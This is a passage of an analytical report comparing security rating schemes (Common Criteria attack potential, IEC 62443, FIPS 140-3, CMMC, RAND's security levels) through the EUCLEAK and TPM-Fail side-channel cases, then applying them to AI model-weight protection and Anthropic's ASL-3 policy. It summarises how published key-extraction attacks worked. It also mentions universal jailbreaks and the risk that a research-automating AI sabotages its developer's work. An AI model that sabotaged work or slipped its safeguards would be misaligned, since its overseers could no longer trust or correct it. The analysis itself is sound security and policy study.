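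The total puts the attack in a band. The right-hand column gives the most demanding vulnerability component that a product can still pass if the attack works on it.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Highest component still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

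A product with a weakness known to the evaluators can therefore pass AVA_VAN.5, the component in EAL6 and EAL7, if exploiting the weakness is rated at 25 points or more.

Adding the points treats the factors as partly interchangeable. Better equipment can replace months of work, for example, so evaluators score the combination with the lowest total. The methodology describes the values as "not mathematically proven", and evaluators may need to adjust them for a particular technology.

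The methodology defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but motivation gets no points. Except at the extremes, it is hard to infer the likelihood of an attack from the attacker's motivation, and the value of an asset is subjective. Motivation matters earlier, when the developer decides which attackers the product should resist, because a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the skills and tools the attack needs.

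### Scoring EUCLEAK

EUCLEAK is a laboratory attack on certified security chips that Thomas Roche and others at the research company NinjaLab published in 2024. According to Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, it exploits a subtle, long-standing leak in an Infineon chip. YubiKey 5 login tokens and many other devices contain this chip. The leak is a side channel, meaning that information escapes through a physical effect, here the chip's electromagnetic emissions. NinjaLab showed that an attacker could extract a token's secret signing key and use it to clone the token. Infineon quickly fixed the fault, and YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable.

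An official rating would come out of discussions between the chip's developer, the testing laboratory and the certification body. The sum below is only an illustration, and it assumes that the researchers worked from public information for two to three months and that a thief would need the victim's token for less than a day.

Three months' work scores 10. Devising a new attack on a chip takes an expert, which adds 6. Public information adds nothing, and easy access adds 1. Equipment for capturing electromagnetic signals counts as specialised, which adds 4. The total is 21, in the High band, so a chip with this weakness should fail AVA_VAN.5. The methodology gives the same example, in which a successful 21-point attack contradicts a claim to AVA_VAN.5.

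The result depends heavily on how long the attack takes to develop. The other four factors come to 11 points, so two weeks' work would make the attack Enhanced-Basic and two months' work would make it Moderate. Five months' work would bring the total to 26, and the same chip with the same leak could pass. Development time is hard to measure because someone has to decide whether to count dead ends and experience gained on earlier attacks.

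### The smartcard table

Smartcards and similar devices have their own points table, which also suits the chip in a login token. The discussion below uses the draft in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). ENISA's page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), gives the final version, dated 16 December 2025, as the applicable one.

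Evaluators using this table score an attack twice, once for developing and demonstrating it and once for repeating it on another device. People who rely on smartcard certificates want to know how hard each is, since repeating an attack may be much easier once someone publishes a script. The evaluators assume a different attacker repeats it with full instructions, then add the two scores. Under the same assumptions as before, and if the second attacker is also an expert who finishes within a day, EUCLEAK scores as follows.

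| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than one month: 5 | Less than one day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 13 | 11 |

The overall score is 24. In a talk at the International Cryptographic Module Conference, Slegers said the attacker's limit on the smartcard scale is 31 points, so the chip also fails under this table, by a wider margin.

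The two tables give different results when the research takes longer. Five months' work on EUCLEAK scores 26 in the general table, which is enough for the chip to pass AVA_VAN.5. In the smartcard table, an evaluator who can justify the exceptional rating for more than four months adds one point, for a total of 25, and the chip still fails. It would pass only if repeating the attack were also very slow, which would remove most of the reason to steal a login token.

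A rating can also go down with time. When someone invents a new type of attack, evaluators give points for its initial development time only until a date set by the certification body. The security firm NCC Group set out to reproduce EUCLEAK in late 2024, as Kondziela describes, and had the published research to work from. A chip that passed when a technique was new can therefore fail later, even if the chip is unchanged.

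The smartcard table also has no row for the window of opportunity, which matters for a login token. It counts the samples an attacker needs, on the assumption that the attacker can buy or otherwise obtain them. An owner who notices that a token is missing can cancel it, so a thief who wants to use a clone has to borrow the token and return it undetected. The table gives no separate points for that difficulty, although a longer attack scores more for time.

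ENISA expects the AVA_VAN.5 testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, and says that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking one. For attacks that would take longer, the evaluator has to extrapolate from partial results, which works when the evaluator knows which attack to extrapolate. If an attack depends on a leak that nobody suspects, the evaluator has only those few months to find it.

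*Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), another ENISA document, has its own factors and range of values. An attack potential of 24 points therefore means little unless the reader knows which table it came from.

### IEC 62443: levels for industrial control systems

IEC 62443 grades protection from 1 to 4 according to the adversary. The definitions below come from a white paper by ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standards. The examples come from the documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform.

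| Level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental violation | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low | Automated attacks on many plants at once |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate | Experts, including companies, who attack for profit |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High | Government organisations with specific targets |

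IEC 62443 and RAND both abbreviate their levels as SL, so a supplier's "SL4" might mean IEC 62443's highest level or RAND's second highest. Only RAND's level specifies the attacker's budget and head count.

Means and skills are the same at Levels 3 and 4, which differ only in resources and motivation. An investigator who recovers the attackers' tools after a break-in may be able to rule out Level 2, but can rarely tell from the tools alone whether the attackers were at Level 3 or Level 4. "Moderate" and "extended" are also vague enough that two careful assessors could disagree about the same criminal group.

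Unlike the Common Criteria points table, IEC 62443 takes the attacker's motivation into account. This makes sense when a plant's owner is deciding how much protection to buy, because a power station that a hostile government wants to disable needs more protection than an identical one that nobody wants to attack. A laboratory testing a pump controller, however, can't measure how badly anyone wants to break it.

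### Target, capability and achieved levels

A level number in IEC 62443 can mean three different things:

- The target level (SL-T) is the level that a plant's owner decides it needs.
- The capability level (SL-C) is the level that a component or system can provide.
- The achieved level (SL-A) is the level that the installed system reaches.

The owner first divides the plant into zones, which group equipment by risk, and the "conduits" that carry communications between them. According to the IEC, the owner then sets a target level for each zone and conduit based on threat and risk. According to *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security*, documentation from the chip maker Microchip, the owner next buys components with known capability levels, installs them and checks whether the achieved level is at least as high as the target.

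Suppose a water company sets a target of Level 3 for the zone that controls its pumps. It buys a controller with a capability of Level 3, but the installer leaves a remote-maintenance account open with a password that every contractor knows. The controller could still identify each user individually if configured properly, so its capability is still Level 3. But the zone may achieve only Level 1, because anyone who once worked there can log in.

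Conversely, a zone may meet its target level even if a controller in it could not be certified at that level. For example, an old controller with a capability of Level 1 might be protected by compensating countermeasures, such as a locked building and a separate device that checks every command sent to it.

A buyer therefore needs to know which of the three levels a certificate describes. Part 3-3 of the series, which Europe adopted as CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019* (2019), sets technical requirements for control systems and defines only capability levels, not target or achieved levels. A certificate against this part is good evidence about the equipment on delivery, but not about whether the water company's installer closed the account.

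The achieved level is closest to what the owner wants to know, but it is the hardest to certify because it depends on passwords, staff and maintenance, and so can fall the week after an inspection. In Microchip's account, the owner makes the final check, which is a self-assessment unless the owner brings in someone independent.

If an AI developer announced that it was "at SL3", it might mean that SL3 is its goal, that its equipment supports the SL3 measures, or that its system as operated can likely thwart OC3 attackers. RAND has no separate names for these three meanings, and only the last matches its definition of SL3.

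### What each method ranks

| | Attack potential | IEC 62443 | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | One attack on one product | An adversary | A reference operation |
| How it expresses the rank | Points | Words such as "low" and "extended" | Staff, time, money and starting access |
| Motivation | No points | Part of the definition | Partly, through the priority of the operation |

EUCLEAK gets a score under the Common Criteria but no level under IEC 62443 or RAND's method. Its means are sophisticated, so under IEC 62443 the adversary could be at Level 3 or Level 4, depending on their resources and motivation, which can't be inferred from the attack alone. Under RAND's method, EUCLEAK would be one technique that a criminal gang or a state might use within a larger operation. The gang would still have to find out who holds a useful token, get hold of it, and use the access before anyone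 noticed.

Attack potential is the most precise of the three because it covers the least. Evaluators can argue about whether an attack took two months or three, and can calculate what difference it makes. RAND's categories suit an organisation better, because nobody could list and score every attack on a company with thousands of employees and computers.

None of the three gives much weight to how many victims one successful attack can reach. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, says in slides on rating attacks that scalable attacks are catastrophic and that remote attacks on connected devices are of much greater interest than physical ones. The smartcard table accounts for scale only when an attack reveals a master key that every device shares. Repeating the attack then earns no points, which lowers the score and makes the product more likely to fail.

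### A cheap way into a strong system

The Common Criteria methodology includes an example of a network with terminals that anyone can walk up to. Users choose pass numbers of four to six digits, without repeated digits or simple sequences. In the worst case, everyone chooses four digits. That gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 numbers, and excluding 14 sequences leaves 5,026. Six wrong guesses lock a terminal for an hour, but the count resets after five minutes. An attacker can therefore average about one guess a minute without locking the terminal, and would need about 42 hours to try half the numbers.

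This attack scores one point for time. It needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, so it scores nothing for those. It scores at most four points for opportunity because nobody controls access to the terminals. The total of one to five points is rated Basic, and a product open to a Basic attack fails every vulnerability component.

Suppose the network encrypts its files and keeps the key in a chip on which the best known attack scores 30. A government laboratory that stole the chip would probably get nothing from it, but a visitor with no training could read the files over a few days by guessing the pass number of someone who has access. The network's resistance depends on its easiest attack, which scores one to five points, so the strength of the chip doesn't raise it.

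All three methods give the right answer if the assessor examines the whole network, not just the chip. RAND's reference operation for OC1 is one person working for several days, so the network does not even meet SL1.

According to the methodology, several vulnerabilities that each indicate high resistance may together justify a lower rating, because one can make another easier to exploit. Evaluators have no formula for this adjustment. GlobalPlatform lists multi-part attacks as "not really considered" in the existing approach. This is a serious gap for connected systems, where intruders commonly work in several steps.

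### Can attackers be put in a single order?

A numbered scale of attackers depends on the assumption that a system that stops a stronger attacker also stops every weaker one. One way to make this exact is to say that attacker A is at least as strong as attacker B if every system that stops A also stops B. Attackers form a single order if, for any two of them, one is at least as strong as the other.

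A trusted insider and a remote state group fail this test. The insider is one employee with a login and an ordinary laptop. The state group has 100 specialists and a year to work, but operates entirely from abroad. Consider two archives that hold the same valuable file:

- The isolated archive has no network connection, and any of its 40 employees can copy the file to a disk. The state group cannot reach it, but the insider can take the file in an afternoon.
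- The connected archive is on the internet and runs software with a flaw that only the state group knows about. Copying a file needs the approval of two people, so the insider fails on their own, while the state group gets in and bypasses the approval system.

The insider is the stronger attacker against the isolated archive, and the state group is the stronger attacker against the connected one, so no single scale can rank the two correctly.

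Attack potential obscures this problem because it scores attacks as though every attacker starts with the same knowledge and access. Suppose an attack takes a proficient person one day with standard equipment and easy access, but needs critical design information. It scores 3 + 1 + 11 = 15 points, which is Moderate. The 11 points reflect how hard it would be for an outsider to get the information. An engineer who wrote the design already has it, so for them the attack is worth 4 points, which is Basic.

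Quite different attackers can also get the same score. A layman who needs five months with public information and ordinary tools scores 15, and so does an expert who needs two weeks with bespoke equipment. A persistent hobbyist could manage only the first attack.

IEC 62443 has the same difficulty because its four properties rise together. A disgruntled plant engineer may have the high motivation of Level 4 and the plant-specific skills of Levels 3 and 4, but only the simple means and low resources of Level 2. No level describes this person, who is among the more plausible attackers on a plant.

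RAND's categories do form a single order, because RAND defines each one as having all the capabilities of those below it. An OC4 operation can therefore do anything an OC3 insider can. This is a reasonable assumption about a determined state, which can bribe an employee or get its own agent hired. The remote group above is weaker than OC4 in that respect, and a company protecting itself against OC4 should allow for an opponent that recruits insiders.

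But states also run operations without recruiting anyone. RAND's scale doesn't rank a developer higher for resisting only those operations, or for stopping criminal gangs but not its own staff. The isolated archive would keep out 100 foreign specialists for a year, but it would rank no higher than SL2 because a single employee can steal the file.

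## Whether a level in one scheme can be converted into a level in another

The schemes all number their levels from 1, stopping at 3, 4, 5 or 7. Levels with the same number, such as FIPS 140-3 Level 3, CMMC Level 3 and SL3, may not be even roughly equivalent. An exact conversion would require all systems with a given level in one scheme to share a level in the other, so two systems that match in the first scheme and differ in the second are enough to rule it out.

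FIPS 140-3 Level 3 does not correspond to a particular SL, or even guarantee a minimum one. Suppose two AI developers buy the same Level 3 module to hold the keys to their model weights. One keeps the decrypted weights on an isolated machine that nobody can copy from, and might reach SL4 if its other defences are good enough. The other leaves a decrypted copy on a public web server, where anyone can download it, and does not reach SL1.

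### One storage system in four schemes

A hypothetical company keeps its encrypted model weights on a server. It uses commercial storage software and stores the keys in a hardware module. The company also has a small contract to supply the army with a translation tool, and it keeps the unpublished delivery timetable on the same server. Its defences against outsiders are decent, but any of 60 engineers can copy the decrypted weights to a laptop.

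| Scheme | What the result covers | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The storage software | EAL4 | Evaluators read the design documents and some of the source code, and tested the product against Enhanced-Basic attack potential |
| FIPS 140-3 | The key module | Level 3 | The module's lowest rating in the eleven areas is 3 |
| CMMC | The systems that handle the army's information | Level 1 (Self) | The timetable is FCI, and the company reports that it meets the 15 requirements |
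| RAND | Every route by which a thief could get the weights | SL2 | The system can likely thwart most opportunistic professionals, but one disgruntled engineer could take the weights |

The results are 4, 3, 1 and 2, and all are accurate. Only the last, SL2, concerns the weights themselves. RAND does not certify anyone against its levels, so the SL2 result rests on the judgement of whoever assigned it. The company reported the CMMC result itself.

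### Changing one fact at a time

The next table changes one fact about the system in each row and leaves everything else as it was.

| Change | Common Criteria | FIPS 140-3 | CMMC | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | EAL4 | Level 3 | Level 1 | SL2 |
| The army sends a CUI document | EAL4 | Level 3 | Level 2 required | SL2 |
| A laboratory evaluates the same software more deeply | EAL5 | Level 3 | Level 1 | SL2 |
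| The company buys a Level 4 key module | EAL4 | Level 4 | Level 1 | SL2 |
| Someone publishes a way into the network that a lone specialist can use | EAL4 | Level 3 | Level 1 | SL1 |

The CUI document immediately changes the level the company needs, but the company holds Level 2 only after it has scored itself against the 110 requirements. Some of the measures it adds to meet them might also protect the weights. If the company replaced its weights with those of a far more capable and dangerous model, all four results would stay the same, although it would have good reason to aim for a higher SL.

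For software to pass an EAL5 evaluation, the vendor must already have built it in the modular way that EAL5 requires. Passing therefore doesn't change how well the software protects the weights, but it gives the company better evidence of that protection. If the evaluators find a flaw and the vendor fixes it, the software improves, but buyers of that version benefit equally even if the evaluation doesn't end in a certificate.

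The lowest area rating sets the overall level, so a manufacturer that improves only the casing still has a Level 3 module. Even the FIPS level can therefore stay the same when tamper protection improves. Neither module stops the engineers from copying the weights after decryption.

The likely attacker can change in two ways. If a foreign intelligence service becomes interested in the weights, the system is still at SL2, because it would still stop the same attackers, but SL2 is no longer enough. If attackers become more capable, as in the last row of the table, the system's level falls, but the EAL4 certificate is still a correct record of the evaluation, the module has the same casing, and the company's last self-assessment still stands.

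If the company also removed the engineers' ability to copy the weights and strengthened its defences against criminal gangs, the system might reach SL3, but the other three results would not change.

### Schemes that combined features and assurance

Conversion was easier to attempt when a single grade covered several properties. The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book, sorted operating systems into seven classes. From lowest to highest, these were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. Each class set requirements for both the system's functions and the evidence that they worked, and the department designed the classes around its own policy for keeping classified information secret.

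A bundle like this suits a buyer with the same needs as the department. It does not fit well with a product that does one simple thing but has been examined very thoroughly, such as the one-way network device that can reach EAL7.

Four European governments treated security functions, confidence in those functions and strength of mechanisms separately in the Department of Trade and Industry's *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), usually called ITSEC. A developer listed its own security functions or adopted one of ten example classes. Evaluators then rated their confidence that the functions worked correctly from E0, for inadequate, to E6. They separately rated the mechanisms' strength against direct attack as basic, medium or high. Two products could both be rated E3 even if one had a strength rating of basic and the other high.

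ITSEC came with an official conversion to the Orange Book:

| Orange Book class | ITSEC functions | ITSEC evaluation level |
|---|---|---|
| D | Any | E0 |
| C1 | F-C1 | E1 |
| C2 | F-C2 | E2 |
| B1 | F-B1 | E3 |
| B2 | F-B2 | E4 |
| B3 | F-B3 | E5 |
| A1 | F-B3 | E6 |

Each successful Orange Book class converts to two ITSEC values, a functionality class and an evaluation level. E3 alone does not correspond to B1, because a product rated E3 might have quite different functions, and five of ITSEC's ten example functionality classes have no Orange Book counterpart. As the last two rows show, going from B3 to A1 raised only the evaluation level, while each step from C1 to B3 also changed the functions.

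The four governments qualified even this table, calling it the "intended correspondence" and expecting it to hold for products whose developers had aimed at both schemes. The Orange Book required evidence of the developer's own tests at C1, but that evidence was optional at E1, so the two levels matched only if the sponsor had supplied it. These qualifications were needed even though one scheme's example classes were written to match the other's, so a usable table is much less likely for schemes that measure unrelated properties.

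ITSEC also left out tamper-resistant enclosures and the control of electromagnetic emissions, so an E6 rating with high-strength mechanisms does not cover the casing, which FIPS levels do grade.

The Common Criteria kept the European separation. According to a Common Criteria Project brochure, a Security Target in the 1998 version could also include a claim about the minimum strength of the functions.

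The same question arises in FIPS 140, because a software module depends on the operating system beneath it. In its 2009 draft of FIPS 140-3, NIST described an operating system suitable for Level 2 by its functions. The system had to control access by role or, at a minimum, let administrators put users into groups with restrictive permissions. It also had to stop unauthorised people from running, changing or reading the cryptographic software. From such a description, a buyer can learn which functions are present, but not how carefully anyone has checked them.

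### TPM-Fail: one leak and several certificates

Most modern computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and signs with them on request, so that even someone who controls the operating system never sees a key. Some TPMs are separate chips and others are firmware on a small processor in the computer's chipset. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) measured how long TPMs from Intel, STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Nuvoton took to produce signatures.

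For each elliptic-curve signature of the type they attacked, called ECDSA, a TPM picks a fresh secret number *k*, the nonce. It publishes two values, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*H* + *d* × *r*) mod *n*

where *H* is a digest of the message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can rearrange the equation to get *d*.

The STMicroelectronics chip skipped the leading zero bits of the nonce *k*, so it signed faster when there were more of them. Each additional zero shortened signing by about 200,000 cycles of the computer's main processor. About one nonce in 256 begins with eight zeros. The researchers collected 40,000 signatures in about 80 minutes and kept the fastest 35, assuming their nonces began with eight zeros. They then recovered the private key by combining these partial clues using lattice reduction, a method that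 can find unusually small solutions to a set of equations.

Intel's firmware TPM leaked timing information in steps of four zeros, and the researchers recovered its key from about 1,250 signatures, collected in less than four minutes. They could also recover the key from a server that used Intel's TPM to prove its identity to users of a private network. This took a little over five hours and required timing about 44,000 connection attempts from another machine. Infineon's chip varied in its ECDSA timing, but the researchers found no way to exploit this. Nuvoton's chip took constant time for these signatures.

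Moghimi and colleagues conclude that a remote attack can extract keys from a certified TPM, but this goes slightly beyond their experiments. They attacked the certified STMicroelectronics chip from an administrator's account on the same computer, and ran the network attack against Intel's TPM, for which they name no certificate. The local attack still shows a serious failure in the certified chip, because a TPM should protect its keys from a compromised operating system.

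### What the certificates covered

In December 2016, the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certified the STMicroelectronics chip, the ST33TPHF2ESPI with firmware 73.00. The level was EAL4 augmented with ALC_FLR.1, for handling flaws, and AVA_VAN.4, for resistance to Moderate attack potential (ANSSI, 2016). In June 2017, the agency extended the certificate to firmware 73.04 (ANSSI, 2017), the version that Moghimi and colleagues later broke.

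The Common Criteria certificate covered timing attacks. The chip's protection profile requires protection against side-channel attacks, and according to Moghimi and colleagues this includes timing attacks. The evaluators reported finding no exploitable weakness at AVA_VAN.4. ANSSI warned that certification does not guarantee that a product is free of exploitable flaws. In 2017 it added that a certified product's resistance declines with time and that it had not analysed new attacks for the extension. These warnings do little to excuse the flaw, since programmers already knew how to make signing take constant time.

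Whether the attack needed only Moderate potential depends on how evaluators would score it. On the general points table, expertise, access and public information come to 7 points, as they did for EUCLEAK, and an ordinary computer adds nothing. If the attack took between two and three months to develop, that adds 10 points. The total of 17 is in the Moderate band, so the chip should have failed AVA_VAN.4. If evaluators also gave 4 points for the researchers' custom measuring software, the total would be 21 and the chip could pass. The 2016 evaluators used the smartcard table, which ANSSI describes as more demanding than the general one, so a failure seems more likely.

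The chip's FIPS validations did not offer the same assurance. NIST's notes to its 2009 draft list requirements against non-invasive attacks, which include timing attacks, among the differences from FIPS 140-2. A FIPS 140-2 level therefore did not measure resistance to timing attacks. It reflected requirements such as tamper-evident seals and login rules, which do not affect how long a signature takes.

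The FIPS records for this chip also list more than one level. NIST's *Certificate #3680* lists Level 1 overall and Level 3 for physical security. NIST's *Certificate #2795*, which describes the chip as following an older version of the TPM specification, also lists Level 1 overall. STMicroelectronics' *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2020) lists Level 2 and covers firmware 49.04, which is 73.04 written in hexadecimal. STMicroelectronics' product page lists Level 1 for both of the chip's modes and Level 2 in TPM 2.0 mode.

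Even the Common Criteria result depends on the reader's country. The worldwide recognition agreement covers this certificate only up to EAL2 plus flaw handling, while a European agreement covers smartcards and similar devices up to EAL7. A buyer could therefore truthfully describe the same chip with the number 1, 2, 3 or 4. Nobody could have identified the leak from any of these numbers, though AVA_VAN.4 and the protection profile did cover the relevant kind of attack.

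The company's later documents show how independent the results are. STMicroelectronics' *ST33TPHF2ESPI, ST33TPHF20SPI, ST33TPHF2EI2C and ST33TPHF20I2C TPM 2.0 security recommendations* (2020) lists firmware 73.00 and 73.04 as vulnerable and recommends a firmware update and new ECDSA keys, because an attacker may already have the old ones. The company issued this version of the document in May 2020, and its FIPS security policy from July 2020 still lists both firmware versions at Level 2.

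A sales leaflet from STMicroelectronics describes a later TPM with EAL4+ and FIPS 140-2 Level 2, the same main levels as the vulnerable chip. A buyer who saw only those levels could not tell the two chips apart. But the later chip's evaluation included AVA_VAN.5, in which evaluators imitate a High attacker. The vulnerable chip's evaluators had used AVA_VAN.4, one step lower, and so had imitated only a Moderate attacker.

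### Why the levels might still be correlated

Levels can't be converted exactly between schemes, but a high level in one could still make a high level in another more likely. An organisation that pays for a thorough evaluation usually has a security budget, competent staff and demanding customers. ITSEC makes a similar assumption within its own scheme, treating it as unlikely that anyone would combine high confidence in a product's correctness with a requirement for weak mechanisms.

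Schemes also borrow requirements from one another, so a few narrow inferences are possible. CMMC Level 2 requires FIPS-validated encryption, and the lowest FIPS level is 1. A contractor that fully meets this requirement therefore uses at least one module at Level 1 or above, which might be a free software library. A facility that complies with the SL5 Task Force's draft has encryption devices at FIPS Level 3 or above on its links between sites. These inferences cover only the borrowed requirement and don't work in reverse, since a company can buy the same encryption devices and meet none of the draft's other requirements.

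There is less evidence that levels in different schemes generally correlate. Janovsky and colleagues found a link between particular requirements and fewer vulnerabilities within the Common Criteria. This does not show that products with a high EAL also have a high FIPS level, or that their owners can resist stronger attackers.

Researchers could partly test whether levels convert between schemes, because sec-certs hosts documents from both the Common Criteria and FIPS programmes. They could check whether products with a higher level in one scheme also tend to have a higher level in the other. They would have to compare products of the same type, since some types, such as smartcard chips, may score well in both schemes. Products with both certificates are also a selected group, because their makers were willing to pay for two certifications. RAND's levels would be much harder to include without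 assessed systems to compare.

A correlation between levels in two schemes would also weaken if buyers began to rely on it. If customers accepted a FIPS Level 3 module as evidence of SL3, a developer could buy the module and leave its 60 engineers able to copy the weights, because changing how they work would cost more and customers wouldn't give it any extra credit. More systems would then have Level 3 modules but only SL2 defences, so the module would become weaker evidence of a system's SL.

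## What current commitments, laws and audit proposals ask to have verified about weights

AI developers already use levels in their own commitments on weight security, but the names are easy to misread. A customer could easily mistake Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard for RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind uses RAND's numbers but adds a level. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" describe how dangerous a model is, not how well the company protects its weights.

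### Which attackers Anthropic's ASL-3 covers

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) has a deployment standard, which aims to stop people misusing a model through the ordinary product, and a security standard, which aims to stop theft. Anthropic first applied both standards to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Anthropic's security standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Version 2.2 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, sorts these attackers into groups.

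| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new attack methods or by compromising an insider |
| Criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks from unpublished software flaws |
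| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Employees who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access |
| Employees without such access | |

The list covers most attacker groups, but it leaves out the outsiders most likely to succeed. Anthropic left them out because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm they could already do. The list therefore depends partly on how useful the stolen model would be to each group. That reasoning has a gap, because a group that gains little from the weights could sell or publish them, and a less capable group might then gain a good deal.

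Anthropic calls employees without access to the systems that process model weights a "basic" insider risk and employees with access a "sophisticated" one, regardless of their skill. A junior engineer who may request an hour's access therefore ranks as a more sophisticated risk than a skilled hacker in the sales department who has no access.

A company that only met ASL-3 would fall short of SL3, because RAND's OC3 category includes an insider with significant access. In the earlier example, all 60 engineers who can copy the decrypted weights are sophisticated insiders. An assessor using only the ASL-3 attacker list would have no reason to mark the company down for them, although the standard separately calls for keeping access to the weights to a minimum.

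Before May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company widened the exclusion. Anthropic thought the danger from chemical and biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a "universal jailbreak" (a general method of getting around a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause than theft. Because few employees could steal the weights, Anthropic thought they did not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, the company was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

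The argument is plausible about likelihood but weaker about consequences. If an engineer copies the weights and posts them online, many people get an unguarded model, which is the situation Anthropic feared from jailbreaks. The developer cannot recall the weights after that, as it could patch a jailbreak.

### What Anthropic counted as evidence for ASL-3

Besides the list of attackers, the 2025 standard expected mechanisms such as encryption, physical security and traps for intruders. It also expected roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. That figure measures effort, so a badly run team of the required size would satisfy it.

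Anthropic had to develop plans for audits, which it expected to include independent validation of its threat modelling, a check of whether a sample of its controls worked in operation, and regular attacks by independent expert testers. But the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the company had met the standard, and they had to reapprove the measures at least once a year.

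Anthropic's online version history (2026) contains a more concrete list from October 2024, which the company described as non-binding. Anthropic planned to require a hardware key and approval from several people for access to the weights, to make that access temporary, and to plant fake weights that would reveal an intruder. An assessor could check each measure without deciding which attackers the whole set would stop.

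Temporary access reduces the opportunities for theft, but it does not bring engineers back into scope. Under the 2025 definitions, an employee who can request time-limited access is still a sophisticated insider.

### From a list of controls to an argument

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The policy still uses "ASL-3" for the protections already in place, but it does not repeat the list of attackers. For more capable models, the company found specifying controls in advance too rigid, so the policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue about its security and which attackers the argument should address.

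The table covers the three capability thresholds at which the policy discusses theft of the weights.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, including through theft; precautions against opportunistic theft |
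| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more kinds of use | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Complete ambitious security research projects; log and analyse all critical development work | The same argument for groups backed by top-tier states, probably with security roughly in line with SL4; protection against insiders with the highest access |

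SL4 appears only in the column of recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to unilaterally. It does commit to requiring a strong argument along the lines of those recommendations if it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it will delay development as needed until it can make the argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. An auditor would therefore have to assess Anthropic's competitors before knowing whether the company had bound itself to anything like SL4.

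The recommendation also uses SL4 somewhat differently from RAND. RAND defines the attacker by staff, time and budget. Anthropic would set the requirement by the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, whose members would not have to treat one another as threats. If two rival countries joined such a regime, a data centre in one that could not keep out the other's spies might go from falling short of the recommendation to satisfying it, with no change in its security or its RAND level.

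At the highest threshold, the outcome Anthropic recommends may also demand more than SL4. It concerns attackers backed by top-tier states, whose top-priority operations belong to OC5, a category SL4 does not cover. The word "roughly" and the allowance for treaties may make up the difference, but a developer that built exactly to RAND's SL4 benchmark could still struggle to argue that it had achieved that outcome.

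The recommendation at this threshold reverses the earlier treatment of insiders by covering employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. It concerns misuse and tampering as well as theft.

Asking for an argument lets a developer substitute one protection for another, an issue RAND's lists leave unresolved. But two assessors may disagree about whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, though for now each developer judges its own.

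### What Anthropic's roadmap measures

The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company grades itself on. In the edition of 19 October 2026, Anthropic plans to substantially harden its systems against attempts to compromise model weights and training by 1 July 2027, and will try to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, as it builds more of its own facilities.

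The same passage describes security as a matter of the weakest link, which fits poorly with counting improvements. If a list had 40 items and the company finished 36, it would presumably meet the goal, even though a thief would look for the other four. FIPS 140-3 avoids this problem by setting a module's overall level to the lowest rating it receives in any area.

Anthropic is also careful about what it promises for ASL-3. It will keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today, but it cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is fair, because a company cannot control how its attackers improve. However, this means the promise covers the protections themselves, although the standard is about how well they work against attackers. An auditor could confirm in 2028 that every protection from 2026 was still working without knowing whether the company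 was still highly protected against most attackers.

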